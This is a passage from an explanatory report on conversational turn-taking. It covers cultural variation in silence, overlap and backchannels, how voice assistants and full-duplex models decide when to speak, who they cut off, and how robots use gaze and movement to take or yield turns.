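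An undergraduate thesis, Garcia Hernandez's *Silence in Interaction* (2024), tested a national generalisation more directly by comparing speakers of Dutch with speakers of Papiamento, a creole language of Aruba, Bonaire and Curaçao. A popular theory divides cultures into "low-context" ones, which spell things out, and "high-context" ones, which leave more to the situation. On that theory, Papiamento speakers should have minded silence less. Longer delays lowered ratings in both groups, with no significant difference in how strongly the groups reacted. If anything, the effect looked clearer among the Papiamento speakers. One student project can't disprove the theory, but the predicted difference had a reasonable chance of appearing in this one.

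How listeners judge a slow reply can depend more on who is speaking than on where the listener comes from. In *The evolution of silence*, Matzinger, Pleyer and colleagues played 100 Polish listeners short staged conversations in which a native speaker or a Chinese learner of Polish replied after 200 or 1,200 ms. When native speakers took 1,200 ms to agree to a request, listeners thought them less willing. They didn't judge learners this way, presumably because they attributed the delay to speaking a foreign language. Chinese listeners made the same allowance for foreign accents when the researchers reversed the languages.

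Listeners didn't make the same allowance for questions of fact. They rated slow speakers as less knowledgeable and less confident whether or not they had an accent. In the Polish experiment, the accent lowered ratings of knowledge about five times as much as the long pause did, though every answer in the recordings was correct. Some of the accent's effect may come from slower speech, because the learners took about 1.6 times as long to say each answer. Listeners may therefore give a second-language speaker the benefit of the doubt about a favour but not about a trivia question, even in the same conversation.

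### When talking over someone is friendly

People differ more in how they react to overlap than to silence. The linguist Deborah Tannen recorded a Thanksgiving dinner with five friends and analysed it in *Conversational Style* (1984). The New Yorkers at the table asked rapid questions and called out encouragement while someone else was talking. They meant to show interest, and other New Yorkers carried on speaking, often with more energy. Guests from California and England tended to stop when someone talked over them, and some felt crowded out. Tannen called these styles "high-involvement" and "high-considerateness". She argued that such overlap becomes an interruption partly because the other person stops talking.

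The study is based on close observation of one meal and what the guests later told the researcher about it. It can't establish how many New Yorkers talk like this, but it does show why "Americans" is too large a group for a statement about overlap, since friends who shared a table and a language disagreed about it.

Katherine Hilton, then at Stanford, ran a large experiment on what people hear as an interruption. Earlier researchers had mostly counted interruptions in recordings, but their totals were hard to compare because each team defined the word differently. Hilton gave everyone the same clips and asked what they heard. In some, two people talked at once while agreeing with each other and staying on topic. Stanford News reports in *Stanford researcher examines how people perceive interruptions in conversation* that one group of American English speakers, whom Hilton calls "high-intensity"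 speakers, found these conversations engaged, and friendlier than ones with pauses between turns. "Low-intensity" speakers heard any simultaneous talk as a rude interruption, whatever the people in the clip were saying.

The clips were identical, so the difference must come from the listeners. Male listeners were also more likely to judge a woman who interrupted as ruder, less friendly and less intelligent than a man who did (Stanford News, 2018). If users are asked to label interruptions in recordings, their labels will reflect these attitudes.

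In her dissertation, *What does an interruption sound like?*, Hilton also argues that people can interrupt without overlapping anyone. If a speaker pauses in the middle of a story or the solution to a problem, a listener who changes the subject has interrupted them. Her definition is wider than the one used here, which requires overlap, but it describes a real complaint. A system that avoids all simultaneous speech could still cut off a joke before the punchline.

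Another way to tell a contested overlap from a harmless one is to look at how the speakers behave. Emanuel Schegloff, who co-wrote the 1974 paper, analysed many recorded cases in *Overlapping Talk and the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (2000). He sets aside kinds of overlap that speakers don't usually treat as a problem: a reply that starts on the last syllable of a turn, an "mhm", help with a missing word, and things people do together, such as laughing. In the remaining cases, the speakers behave as though only one of them can go on. They raise their volume or pitch, stretch a sound, break off, or repeat a word. Usually one of them gives way within one or two beats, each roughly a syllable long.

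Schegloff's observational method shows how two speakers handled an overlap as it happened, which ratings miss. Acoustic studies mostly agree with him that the louder, higher-pitched overlaps are the competitive ones. But his account doesn't settle the disagreement Hilton found between listeners, because a low-intensity listener will still think two speakers rude for talking at once, even when they show no sign of competing.

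### How often to say "mhm"

Clancy, Thompson and colleagues, in *The conversational use of reactive tokens in English, Japanese, and Mandarin* (1996), counted what listeners say during someone else's turn. Their "reactive tokens" include backchannels such as "mhm" and slightly fuller responses, in which the listener says "really", repeats the speaker's words or finishes the speaker's sentence. These made up roughly a tenth of all changes of speaker in Mandarin, but well over a third in English and Japanese.

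English and Japanese listeners responded about equally often, but at different points. Japanese listeners often responded in the middle of a sentence, at the end of a phrase. Mandarin listeners mostly waited until the sentence could be grammatically complete, and English listeners fell in between. The Japanese pattern resembles the Korean one that Dingemanse and Liesenfeld found.

So "East Asian" is not a useful category for listening sounds. An assistant modeled on Japanese habits would respond several times too often for a Mandarin speaker, and in the middle of sentences. Grouping cultures by their general manners would work no better, since Japanese culture supposedly prizes silence, yet its listeners are among the most vocal.

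Counts like these show what listeners do, but not what it means to speakers. A quiet Mandarin listener may plausibly be letting the speaker finish out of consideration, and a Japanese speaker who hears no "un" or "hai" may wonder whether anyone is there. To test these interpretations, someone could adapt the method Roberts and colleagues used for silence by adding and removing the "mhm"s in one recording and asking people in each country what they think of the listener. Without such a test, the rates are a fair guide to what will sound ordinary but a weak one to what will give offence.

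### Two seconds

Suppose that someone asks, "Are you coming on Saturday?", and hears nothing for two seconds.

If two American friends are on the telephone and a question is followed by two seconds of silence, the caller will probably expect some difficulty and may offer a way out, such as "or are you busy?", as the man asking about the office on Monday did. If the person answering is speaking a second language, the caller may wait to give them time to put a sentence together. At Tannen's dinner table, somebody else might have answered before the two seconds were up.

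In Basso's Cibecue, if the person had lost a husband a few weeks earlier, their silence would have been unrelated to the question about Saturday. A considerate visitor wouldn't have tried to start a conversation with them. And if the question was sent by text message, the sender wouldn't be waiting for a reply yet.

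## How do voice systems decide when to speak, and whom do they cut off?

The simplest voice systems decide when to speak by measuring only how long a silence lasts, whereas a person who hears two seconds of silence after a question can consider who has gone quiet and why. Other systems use the words and intonation before the silence, or predict what both parties will do next. The newest decide many times a second whether to talk.

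### The silence timer

Endpointing is a system's decision that the user has finished a turn. A timer makes that decision like this:

1. A voice activity detector, a small program that tells speech from other sound, checks the microphone signal many times a second.
2. When the speech stops, a clock starts. New speech resets it.
3. When the clock reaches a set limit, the system treats the turn as finished and passes it to the language model.
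4. The model prepares a reply and the system plays it.

*Qwen-Audio real-time voice model*, Alibaba Cloud's documentation for version 3.0 of its voice model, includes sample programs that set the limit to 800 ms in one place and 900 ms in another. The limit doesn't depend on what the user said, so the system waits equally long after "oh two oh" and "goodbye".

A longer silence timer cuts off fewer speakers but delays every reply. Suppose 10% of a speaker's pauses last longer than 0.7 seconds. With a 0.7-second timer, the speaker has a 0.9³ chance, or about 73%, of getting through a turn with three pauses, so the timer cuts off about 27% of those turns. If only 2% of pauses last longer than 1.5 seconds, a 1.5-second timer cuts off 1 − 0.98³ of those turns, or about 6%, but every reply comes at least 1.5 seconds after the user finishes, even if the user never paused mid-turn.

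These numbers are invented, and real pauses can be longer. A timer with the 1.38-second limit from the Turkish recordings may still interrupt at one pause in ten, so it could cut off 27% of turns with three pauses.

The same timer cuts off a slower speaker much more often. Such a speaker might pause five times in a turn, with 30% of the pauses longer than 0.7 seconds and 10% longer than 1.5 seconds.

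| | Cut off by a 0.7 s timer | Cut off by a 1.5 s timer |
|---|---|---|
| First speaker | 27% of turns | 6% of turns |
| Slower speaker | 83% of turns | 41% of turns |

The longer timer adds 0.8 seconds to each reply, or 80 seconds over 100 turns. Over those turns, it prevents 21 interruptions for the first speaker and 42 for the slower one. So the first speaker waits almost four extra seconds for each interruption avoided, and the slower one less than two. If most users resemble the first speaker, a company that sets one timer to please the average user will probably choose a short one.

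An overall interruption rate can also hide how unevenly interruptions fall across users. The calculation assumes that long pauses occur at random, but they probably cluster in certain people. In the extreme case, one user in ten always pauses for more than 0.7 seconds and the other nine never do. If they all pause equally often, 10% of pauses are still too long for the timer. The timer then cuts off 10% of turns instead of 27%, but it cuts off every turn by that one user and none by the others.

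### Using the words and the melody

An endpointer that has the user's words can wait longer after half a phone number than after a whole sentence. Some endpointers judge from a transcript and others from the sound. Umair and colleagues tested language models from 2024 on text alone, feeding them transcripts one word at a time and asking after each word whether a listener could come in. The models did poorly at finding the places where listeners had murmured. Umair and colleagues suspect that models trained mostly on writing haven't learned how spoken turns work. They don't blame the lack of sound, because in experiments they cite, people could anticipate these places from words.

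*HiThink Turn* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses both sound and words. Every 240 ms, it processes the user's speech so far and whether the assistant is talking, then transcribes the speech and chooses one of six labels.

| Label | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | A distant voice too faint to make out | Ignore it |
| Incomplete | "Oh two oh, seven nine" | Wait |
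| Complete | "That's her old number" | Stay quiet, or carry on talking |
| Response | "Can you save that?" | Reply |
| Backchannel | "Mhm", while the assistant talks | Carry on talking |
| Interruption | "No, change the", while the assistant talks | Stop |

The difference between "complete" and "response" matters because a finished sentence doesn't always call for a reply, and a timer can't distinguish the two cases.

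"Interruption" works the other way round, because a request can be clear before it is complete. Chen and colleagues trained the detector to recognise the shortest opening of a sentence that shows the user wants something. When the assistant could act on these openings, it successfully handled 98% of interruptions in their test, up from 89%, and the average decision time in the successful cases fell from 3.4 to 1.3 seconds. That is still far longer than the 200 ms Lu and colleagues recommend. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the first syllable of an objection can sound much like the first syllable of an "mhm".

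Even this detector partly relies on silence. It labelled some finished English sentences as incomplete, often because the recording stopped right after the last word. Adding 0.3 seconds of silence corrected 61.5% of these errors. In a benchmark of mid-turn pauses, it still triggered a response 23% of the time.

Current products use similar methods. *Voxtral 3*, a set of speech models and tools from the French company Mistral, combines transcription, reasoning and speech in one pipeline and detects when the user has finished. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3* explains that in the real-time version, a separate part of the speech-recognition network predicts when the user has finished. The launch page shows a caller giving a reference number as "4402... sorry, 4420 1187". The agent gets the number right, but the demonstration is staged, and two systems mostly missed this kind of correction in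 the Spanish phone test.

Alibaba's version 3.0 model lets developers choose a timer, a detector that combines sound and meaning, or a push-to-talk button. The company says fillers such as "uh" don't interrupt the conversation when the combined detector is on. With the button, users mark the end of their own turns, so anyone with a free hand can avoid being cut off. But Alibaba Cloud requires developers to choose the mode and its settings before any audio arrives. If a user then needs longer pauses, the program has to close the connection and open a new one.

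### Predicting the next two seconds

An endpointer classifies what the user has already said, while voice activity projection predicts who will be speaking over the next two seconds. Erik Ekstedt and Gabriel Skantze introduced voice activity projection in 2022.

The model takes in sound from both parties. It divides the next two seconds into four intervals, ending at 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 2 seconds. The later intervals are longer because precise predictions get harder further ahead. The model treats each party as either mostly speaking or mostly silent in each interval. Two parties and four intervals give eight yes-or-no values, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible futures. The model assigns a probability to each future and updates the probabilities many times a second.

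The system decides whether to speak by adding up the probabilities of the possible futures in which the user soon carries on, and of those in which the assistant takes over. If a user has just read out "seven nine four six" at a level pitch, the totals might be 80% and 10%, so the assistant should wait. As the user reaches the last digit and the pitch falls, the totals might swap before the user stops speaking. The assistant can then prepare to start within the 200 ms gap typical of human conversation, which a system that relies on a silence timer cannot safely do.

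Nobody has to label the training data, because the next two seconds of any recording show what the model should have predicted. But the model learns the habits of the people in the recordings. In the study of English, Mandarin and Japanese described earlier, Inoue and colleagues found that a model trained on one of the languages predicted poorly in the others. A model trained on all three did about as well in each as a model trained on that language alone.

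This method also has difficulty when a user takes a long time to find a word. If the user spends five seconds tilting a card towards the light, the method may correctly predict that nobody will speak in the next two seconds, but the system still needs another way to work out whose turn it is.

### Deciding many times a second

A projection model produces no speech, so another component has to supply the reply, whereas a full-duplex model can both control the timing and produce the speech.

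In one common design, the model runs on a fixed clock. At each step it takes in the latest slice of the user's audio and its own recent output, then produces the next slice of its own audio, which may be silence. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, uses 80 ms slices, so it has 12.5 chances a second to start, continue or stop speaking. According to *FLM-Audio* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025), models that merge several channels at each step have the shortest delay of any full-duplex design.

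Such a model can keep revising its judgment of whether the user has finished. It can wait through a pause without a fixed delay, and if it starts speaking too early, it can stop at a later step. How long it waits depends mainly on its training, so a developer can't lengthen the wait by changing a setting from 800 ms to 1,200 ms. However, OpenAI lets developers adjust GPT-Live's pace with written instructions.

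Alibaba released a preview of its full-duplex model, Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live, on 30 November 2026. 凤凰网科技's *千问发布全双工语音模型Qwen-Audio-3.1-Live* (2026), a report from the technology desk of a Chinese news site, describes two streams on one timeline, one carrying the user's speech and the other recording whether the model is speaking. The model uses them to decide what to say and when, and can correct itself after stopping needlessly or cutting in. In the published test results, it took its turn in 99% of smooth handovers and kept talking through 97% of backchannels. The report gives no results for people with unusual pauses.

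Alibaba's documentation for version 3.0 also uses the phrase "full-duplex connection", but there it means a network link that carries data both ways at once. The model still needs an endpointer or a button.

### How GPT-Live works

OpenAI's first ChatGPT voice mode passed each turn through three models, which transcribed it, wrote a reply and read the reply aloud. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled sound in a single language model, but that model couldn't start work until a much smaller turn detector had detected the end of the user's turn. OpenAI says the detector relied on silence, so a short pause or background noise could be mistaken for the end of a turn.

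With GPT-Live, OpenAI removed the turn detector from the path between the user's microphone and the voice model. Audio now flows in and out continuously, and the model itself determines when to speak. Slow tasks, such as web searches, run separately so that they don't hold up the audio.

A slice of audio that arrives late can cause an audible pause, which a user may hear as reluctance. Uberti and Malkani explain that the network software can stretch the sound slightly to cover the delay, then play it a little faster to catch up.

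GPT-Live passes questions that require a search or long reasoning to a second model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. When a conversation starts, a server opens a session with the second model and loads the conversation so far, so the model is ready before it is needed. GPT-Live can keep talking while the second model works, and adds the answer to the conversation when it arrives.

This removes one wait, but the system must now decide when to deliver the answer. By the time it comes back, the user may have moved on or be halfway through a sentence. Small talk can also cover for a slow search for only so long. Uberti and Malkani acknowledge this limit and count the full round trip to the second model as part of the system's response time.

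OpenAI still needs turns for other purposes. ChatGPT shows the conversation as separate messages, and parts of the company's analytics and safety systems also work with messages. A server therefore reconstructs turns from the continuous sound:

1. It uses partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor.
2. It creates a provisional message, whose words, timing and speaker can all change as more speech arrives.
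3. Once someone has held the floor for long enough, it makes the message final.

A brief "mm hmm" from the assistant may not get its own message, but a longer interjection often does. The server keeps a revisable version of the conversation, which the app displays, and a final version for the record.

Finalising a message in the transcript involves the same tradeoff as detecting the end of a turn. If the server finalises it too early, the transcript comes out in fragments, and if it waits too long, the transcript is late. These mistakes matter less than the turn detector's because the user doesn't hear them and the server can correct the displayed version. OpenAI keeps the assistant's displayed replies coherent even when the user spoke in the middle of them, so a researcher studying interruptions would need the audio to find out who talked over whom.

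In GPT-Live, safety checks can also stop a reply, as the voice model can. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run during the conversation and can interrupt the assistant, play a spoken warning or end the call. The assistant may seem to the user to break off for no reason unless the spoken warning explains why.

OpenAI reports that people strongly preferred GPT-Live to Advanced Voice Mode in paired conversations of five to ten minutes, including on turn-taking and interruptions, but its launch post gives no percentages. Before launch, OpenAI ran the new system silently alongside the old one on a share of real conversations. This test uncovered overloaded components and routing delays, but it couldn't show how users would react to the new system's timing because they heard only the old one.

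Google has published less about how its voice assistant takes turns. TechRadar's *Google just fixed one of the most annoying things* reported in August 2026 that a new model, Gemini 3.5 Live, would better handle interruptions in the middle of a sentence. On the same day, Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026) reported that the model reaching Gemini Live was a transcription model. The model card from Google DeepMind (2026) covers translation and transcription models but no conversational model called 3.5 Live. It is unclear from these accounts whether the improvement comes from better transcription or a new way of taking turns.

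### Who gets cut off

Voice assistants can cut off people with dementia after even a short pause. *Everything Counts* cites work by Addlesee and Eshghi, who found that pauses in the middle of a sentence often triggered a new reply from the assistant, frustrating users who were recognisably still speaking.

Addlesee and Eshghi also studied how an assistant could recover after cutting in. If someone says "What's the capital of" and stops, a helpful listener might ask "The capital of where?", which lets the speaker supply the missing word without starting again. They collected 3,000 such questions from online workers and found that larger language models could produce suitable ones when given examples. We can't tell from the workers' questions how people with dementia would respond to them. Such a question could also interrupt the person again if they only needed more time.

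People who stutter may repeat a sound, stretch it or get stuck on it in silence. A voice activity detector can't distinguish that silence from the end of a turn. In 2023, Colin Lea and colleagues at Apple surveyed 61 people who stutter, and many said that voice assistants often cut them off or misunderstood them. In a second study, 91 people who stutter recorded voice commands and dictation. The researchers used the recordings to tune the endpointer, which detects when someone has finished speaking, and also changed how the system recognised speech and cleaned up repeated words. The revised system cut speakers off 79.1% less often, and its word error rate fell from 25.4% to 9.9%.

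These are the company's own results, and they come from recorded commands rather than live conversations. Still, they suggest that much of the problem came from a setting that suited other speakers. The fix didn't require a full-duplex model, but an endpointer that waits longer also delays replies for people who don't need the extra time.

A fixed timer also gives second-language speakers no extra time, whereas the Polish and Chinese listeners in the last section excused a learner's slow "yes" to a request. The language-learning company Speak tested GPT-Live in its tutor and found that it interrupted learners almost 80% less than earlier turn-based systems. OpenAI published its customer's figure in a product announcement, without giving the number of learners, the original interruption rate or the delay before the tutor's replies.

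Speak's figure is encouraging for learners, but without a reported delay, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from waiting longer. In the invented example, moving from a 0.7-second timer to a 1.5-second one also reduced interruptions by almost 80%, from 27% to 6%. To separate the effects of judgement and waiting, someone would have to compare GPT-Live with a longer timer and record the delays for both.

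Older adults can face both errors in the same conversation. Irfan and colleagues studied 28 Swedish-speaking adults aged 65 and over who talked with a companion robot based on a language model. The robot sometimes replied late and sometimes interrupted them. A shorter silence limit might have reduced the delays but would have made the interruptions worse. The study was a series of design workshops, so it is better evidence of what went wrong than of how often these errors happen to older people in general.

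Age, dementia, stuttering and speaking a second language can also overlap. An assistant can't predict from any of them how long a particular person will pause, and many people in each group may rarely have trouble. Adapting to the pauses a person makes therefore seems safer than guessing a diagnosis from their voice.

### When every sound counts as input

Users can still have to watch what they say even if a voice system never cuts them off. *Everything Counts* examines this using two sets of video recordings. The first, from 2022, shows museum visitors with Pepper, a humanoid robot that followed scripted rules. The second, from 2025, shows people at home using ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode while they played cards or read the newspaper. The paper analyzes what people did from moment to moment but does not count how often they did it.

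In both settings, people spoke as though anything they said might set off an unwanted reply. The machine may treat any speech it detects as something to answer, even if the speech was meant for someone else in the room or only showed that the user was listening. The researchers call this the "omnirelevance" of speech. People still had to manage this risk in 2025, despite major changes in the technology since 2022. The researchers ask whether better microphones have made it worse, since a machine that picks up more speech has more to respond to by mistake.

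Two simple rules are enough to cause the problem. The first is to stop talking when the user makes a sound. An Alibaba sample program for version 3.0, for example, cancels the reply and clears the remaining audio when any speech is detected. The second is to treat the silence after speech as the end of a turn. If a user says "mhm" while the assistant is talking, the first rule stops the assistant and the second makes it reply to "mhm". This would explain what happened to the polite French-speaking listener described earlier.

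A developer can avoid this by switching off the microphone while the assistant talks, but then the user can't interrupt. The same sample program has this option for people without headphones, whose microphones would otherwise pick up the assistant's voice. It also discards the first half-second of sound after the assistant finishes. A user who answers after the usual 200 ms would lose the first 300 ms of the answer, enough to turn "no, Tuesday" into "Tuesday".

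Users can learn to work around such rules. *Everything Counts* cites a study by Oloff of older adults who learned to fit their speech into the periods when a voice assistant was listening. The conversation may then look smooth on a recording because the user has adjusted to the system. In OpenAI's product announcement, Yelp, a customer that uses GPT-Live to answer restaurants' phones, says that callers now speak in fuller, more natural sentences, but it gives no figures. If this is true, callers had been shortening their sentences for the older system, and counting interruptions would not have revealed this.

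## What changes when the assistant has a body?

An assistant on the phone has to make a sound to show that it is still there. A robot or an on-screen character can look away instead, and its camera may pick up the same kind of signal from the user. In the business-card example, a camera might have prevented the mistake by showing that the user was still looking at the card and so had not finished reading it out.

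Gabriel Skantze's review, *Turn-taking in Conversational Systems and Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), covers breathing, gaze and gestures alongside words and intonation. Gesturing through a silence or looking away tends to keep listeners from coming in, according to *Predicting Turn-Taking Outcomes in Multi-Party Conversation* (2026). A robot that turns towards someone or rolls up to them is proposing a conversation, even before it speaks. People on the phone often breathe in audibly before they refuse something, so a robot that breathes in before every reply might sound as if it were about to say no.

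### How a look passes the turn

Most of the experiments concern gaze. Mutlu, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Conversational Gaze Mechanisms for Humanlike Robots*, describe how speakers use it to manage turns. Andrist, Mutlu and Gleicher (2013), in *Conversational Gaze Aversion for Virtual Agents*, measured the timing by filming 24 pairs of strangers as they talked about movies. Together they give this sequence:

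1. Take. As a turn comes to an end, a listener who is ready to speak looks at the speaker.
2. Hold. The new speaker looks away, on average from one second before the first word until 1.3 seconds after it. People did this at 73% of the starts.
3. Hold through a pause. The speaker looks away during a silence to show that there is more to come.
4. Yield. The speaker looks back about 2.4 seconds before the end.

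In a group, the look that yields the turn can also select the next speaker. Suppose a kitchen robot asks Ana and Ben, "Shall I ring the plumber again?" The wording doesn't single out either of them, so under the 1974 rules either may answer. If the robot is looking at Ben as it finishes, it has selected him. If an answer from either will do, the robot can look at one, then the other, and wait for someone to start.

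A look back 2.4 seconds before the end of a turn would give a listener ample time to prepare a reply, but speakers look at their listeners most of the time. The one speaker whose gaze Mutlu and colleagues analysed in detail, a Japanese student, did so for 71 to 76% of his speaking time. A look therefore signals "your turn" only when combined with another cue, such as the end of a question. Looking away is rarer, so it is probably the more informative signal.

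Mutlu and colleagues programmed these signals into Robovie, a humanlike robot with a movable head and eyes, and had it play a travel agent to 72 male Japanese students, two at a time. The robot followed the same script in all 36 sessions, adjusting only to the students' answers. It always treated one student as a partner in the conversation. Depending on the session, it treated the other as a second partner or as a bystander who got a greeting and a few short glances, or it ignored him.

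The robot offered a student the turn 311 times, and the student took it 302 times (97%). Six times, the student passed the turn to the student the robot was ignoring, because they felt awkward about it. The other three times, the student hadn't realised the robot was asking a question.

The 97% figure is weaker evidence for the effect of gaze than it appears, because the robot handed over turns by asking questions, which people tend to answer wherever the speaker is looking, and no group talked to a robot without these gaze signals. Better evidence is that bystanders and ignored students heard the same questions and hardly spoke. Ignored students also liked the robot less than bystanders did, so a greeting and some glances made a difference even to people who had no part in the conversation. An experimenter started each of the robot's turns, so the study did not test whether a robot could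 find the right moment by itself.

### Looking away to hold the turn

In 2013, Andrist and colleagues tested whether a speaker who looks away during a pause is less likely to be interrupted. Twenty-four people talked with life-size characters on a screen. With eight participants, the characters looked away at the moments when people do. With another eight they looked away at the wrong moments, and with the last eight they never looked away.

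One character, Ivy, paused for two to four seconds partway through each answer. People let the pause run significantly longer when Ivy looked away at the right moment than when she stared. They also let it run longer than when she looked away at the wrong moment, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Another character, Norman, worked at a library help desk and took four to ten seconds to answer. People waited longer before repeating their question when Norman looked away at the right moment than when he stared or looked away at the wrong moment.

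In a third task, people rated a character's answers to job-interview questions, and the looks made no difference to how thoughtful the answers seemed. So people may act on this signal without forming any opinion about it. I think the significance tests also overstate the evidence, because they seem to treat each person's five responses to a character as independent, though only eight people saw each version.

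In *Conversational Gaze Aversion for Humanlike Robots*, Andrist, Tan and colleagues (2014) repeated the idea with NAO, a small robot that turned its head because its eyes don't move. The 30 participants took these movements as intentional. The robot managed the floor more effectively with them, so an assistant evidently doesn't need lifelike eyes to hold a turn. The movements also made the robot seem more thoughtful, which they had not done for the on-screen character.

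Gaze cues work only if the person is looking at the robot. *The Effects of Social Gaze in Human-Robot Collaborative Assembly* cites studies in which people paid less attention to a robot's gaze than to a person's, or ignored it. In *Does a robot's gaze aversion affect human gaze aversion?*, a study with 33 participants, people looked away more when the robot kept staring at them. A robot that stares might therefore make users look away in discomfort, then misread this as a wish to keep talking.

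### How long may a robot take to answer?

In *How Quickly Should Communication Robots Respond?*, Shiwa, Kanda and colleagues (2009) varied how long a robot took to reply and asked people which delay they preferred. People gave the highest ratings to a one-second delay, and the researchers recommend a limit of two seconds. The advantage of one second over an immediate reply was slight and not statistically significant, so the result suggests that a one-second delay does no harm, but not that robots should delay on purpose.

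Even so, one second is five times the typical gap between turns in human conversation. In the staged phone calls described earlier, a friend who took 1.2 seconds to say "Sure!" sounded less willing. People may not hear reluctance in a robot's delay. They may also have expected little of robots in 2009, and users of current voice systems could be less patient.

Shiwa and colleagues also had a robot say "etto", a Japanese filler like "well" or "uh", when it needed longer to respond, and people minded a long wait less. *Conversational Fillers for Response Delay Amelioration in Child-Robot Interaction*, a master's thesis, tested "um" and "hmm", along with thoughtful or acknowledging gestures, on nine- and ten-year-olds. The robot seemed faster, more alive and more likeable to the children when it used fillers, and no less intelligent or trustworthy.

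A filler also signals that a reply is coming. If a robot uses one before it knows whether anyone was talking to it, it risks claiming a turn that nobody offered. Looking away is a weaker signal, and the robot can more easily abandon the turn afterward.

### Turn prediction with a camera

Much of the newer work adds visual input to turn-prediction models. Bae and Bennett (2025), in *Multimodal Transformer Models for Turn-taking Prediction*, tested one such model on 60 people, each of whom played a half-hour survival game with an on-screen avatar. The model used the last five seconds of words, sound, the player's facial expressions and game events to estimate whether it would be appropriate for the avatar to speak in the next second. If not, the avatar stayed silent.

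On recordings from an earlier experiment, the model was right 87.3% of the time. Always answering "no" would have scored about 76%, because that share of the samples contained no opening. The model scored 73.4% using facial expressions alone, which is below that baseline, and 79.9% using words alone. It didn't use gaze direction as a separate signal, so these results are poor evidence about the value of gaze.

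Forty people then played with the model switched on and 20 with it off. The table shows how often one party talked over the other, as a percentage of the other's utterances.

| Language | Who talked over the other | Model off | Model on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Avatar | 5.96% | 2.75% |
| Korean | Player | 2.53% | 5.72% |
| English | Avatar | 4.98% | 3.62% |
| English | Player | 2.39% | 2.54% |

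With the model on, the avatar talked over players less often in both languages, but neither drop was statistically significant. The only significant change was that Korean players talked over the avatar more than twice as often. Combining these rates with the average number of utterances gives about eight overlaps per Korean session with or without the model, but players started more of them when it was on.

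Bae and Bennett count all of these as interruptions, whether or not anyone meant to take the floor. Some may have been Korean listening signals, which often overlap the other person's speech. Players might give more of these signals to a partner with better timing. The model didn't improve players' ratings of the avatar in either language.

Turn-taking is harder for robots that join other people's conversations. *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Turn-Taking in Social Robots* (2026) reports the first robot to use voice activity projection with visual input. The robot, Haru, mediates conversations between people, and the method improved predictions of the turn-taking states that matter for that role. A follow-up, *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Social Robot Mediation* (2026), sets out how such predictions should guide where Haru looks and when it steps in. The model can't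 yet run in real time on the physical robot.

Turn-taking errors also have worse consequences when the assistant has a body. A voice assistant that wrongly predicts a user has finished will briefly talk over them, but if the robot Haru wrongly predicts who will speak next, it may turn to that person in front of everyone and so select them as the next speaker.

Each extra person would also multiply the number of possible futures that voice activity projection has to distinguish, from 256 for two people to 4,096 for three and 65,536 for four. *Leveraging Dual-Process Theory for Multimodal Multiparty Turn-Taking Prediction* (2026) instead picks out the few moments when the speaker might change, checks them, and then locates the actual change.

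### Did anyone vary the timing between cultures?

Bae and Bennett's study is cross-cultural in a limited sense. The same model set the avatar's timing in both languages, so the study compares two groups' reactions to one timing policy and can't show whether Koreans and English speakers would prefer different ones. Participants rated their general impressions, such as how likeable and intelligent the avatar seemed. The English speakers were mainly exchange students living in Korea, and some spoke English as a second language.

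Mutlu and colleagues expected that the same gaze signals would work in Japanese and English but that speakers would use them at different rates. They tested only Japanese speakers, and the 2013 experiment with on-screen characters included only native English speakers. Gaze can evidently regulate turns in both languages. But the experiments used different tasks and measures, so comparing them can't show whether a two-second look away means the same thing to Japanese and English speakers.

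In a 2016 doctoral thesis, *Gaze Mechanisms for Situated Interaction with Embodied Agents*, Sean Andrist found that changing the timing of an agent's gaze shifts made it seem introverted or extroverted. Matching the agent's apparent personality to the user's improved motivation in a rehabilitation setting. A cross-cultural study could use the same design, testing several timings with each language group.

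### Interrupting without a word

A robot can disrupt a conversation without speaking by entering a room, stopping in a doorway or reaching across a table. The 1974 turn-taking rules offer little guidance here, because the robot takes no one's turn and movement through a hallway has no transition-relevance places. Yielding is also harder, because a robot that stops in a doorway still blocks it, whereas an assistant that is talking out of place only has to go quiet.

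Research has dealt more with how a robot can announce its movements than with when people accept those movements. Hart and colleagues compared two signals for a mobile robot sharing a hallway with people, a gaze cue from an animated head and an LED turn signal. Such signals are meant to let pedestrians change course in time. Hart and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which lights helped people quickly work out where a drone was about to go and made people more willing to help a robot.

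People may understand where a robot is going and still not want to move aside for it. These studies give no threshold for how close, how often or for what reason a robot may get in the way. The most relevant result on acceptance may be that the bystanders Robovie acknowledged liked it better than the students it ignored did. That gives some reason for a robot to acknowledge the people whose space it crosses, though Robovie wasn't blocking anyone's path.

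### A reminder during a visit

A care home resident is talking with a visitor when a robot arrives to remind her to take a tablet. The tablet can wait twenty minutes, so the robot doesn't need to interrupt, though it might if the dose were urgent.

The robot should stop just inside the door, where Ines and Tom can both see it and neither has to move. Under the 1974 turn-taking rules, they could keep selecting each other for the whole twenty minutes, and the robot would never get a turn. A loudspeaker in the same position would have to speak up or miss its chance. The robot can ask for a turn by looking at whoever is talking as they finish, which leaves them free to offer it one. It shouldn't stare while it waits. Listeners in the movie conversations looked away for about a second at a time, with about seven seconds in between.

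Tom asks, "Did your sister ever sell the house?" and Ines thinks for two seconds. The turn is still hers, though a robot using a silence timer could mistake the pause for an opening. The robot should wait until she has answered and neither of them has chosen the other to speak next. Then it can turn to her and say, "Ines, could I have a moment?" It uses her name because she may be looking at Tom and miss its gaze. A short glance at Tom acknowledges him, and leaving out the word "tablet" keeps her medicine private.

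Majlesi and colleagues found that people talking with a robot kept to the expectations of ordinary social interaction. Ines may therefore respond to the robot as she would to a nurse, by raising a hand and carrying on with her story. The gesture shows that she is keeping her turn, so the robot should go back to the door. If it fell silent but stayed beside her chair, it would still be interrupting.

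## When is it right to speak without being asked?

If the dose had been urgent, the care-home robot might have had to interrupt Ines, even at the risk of reminding her about a tablet she had already taken. Any assistant that can speak unasked risks interrupting someone who doesn't want help, or staying silent when someone does.

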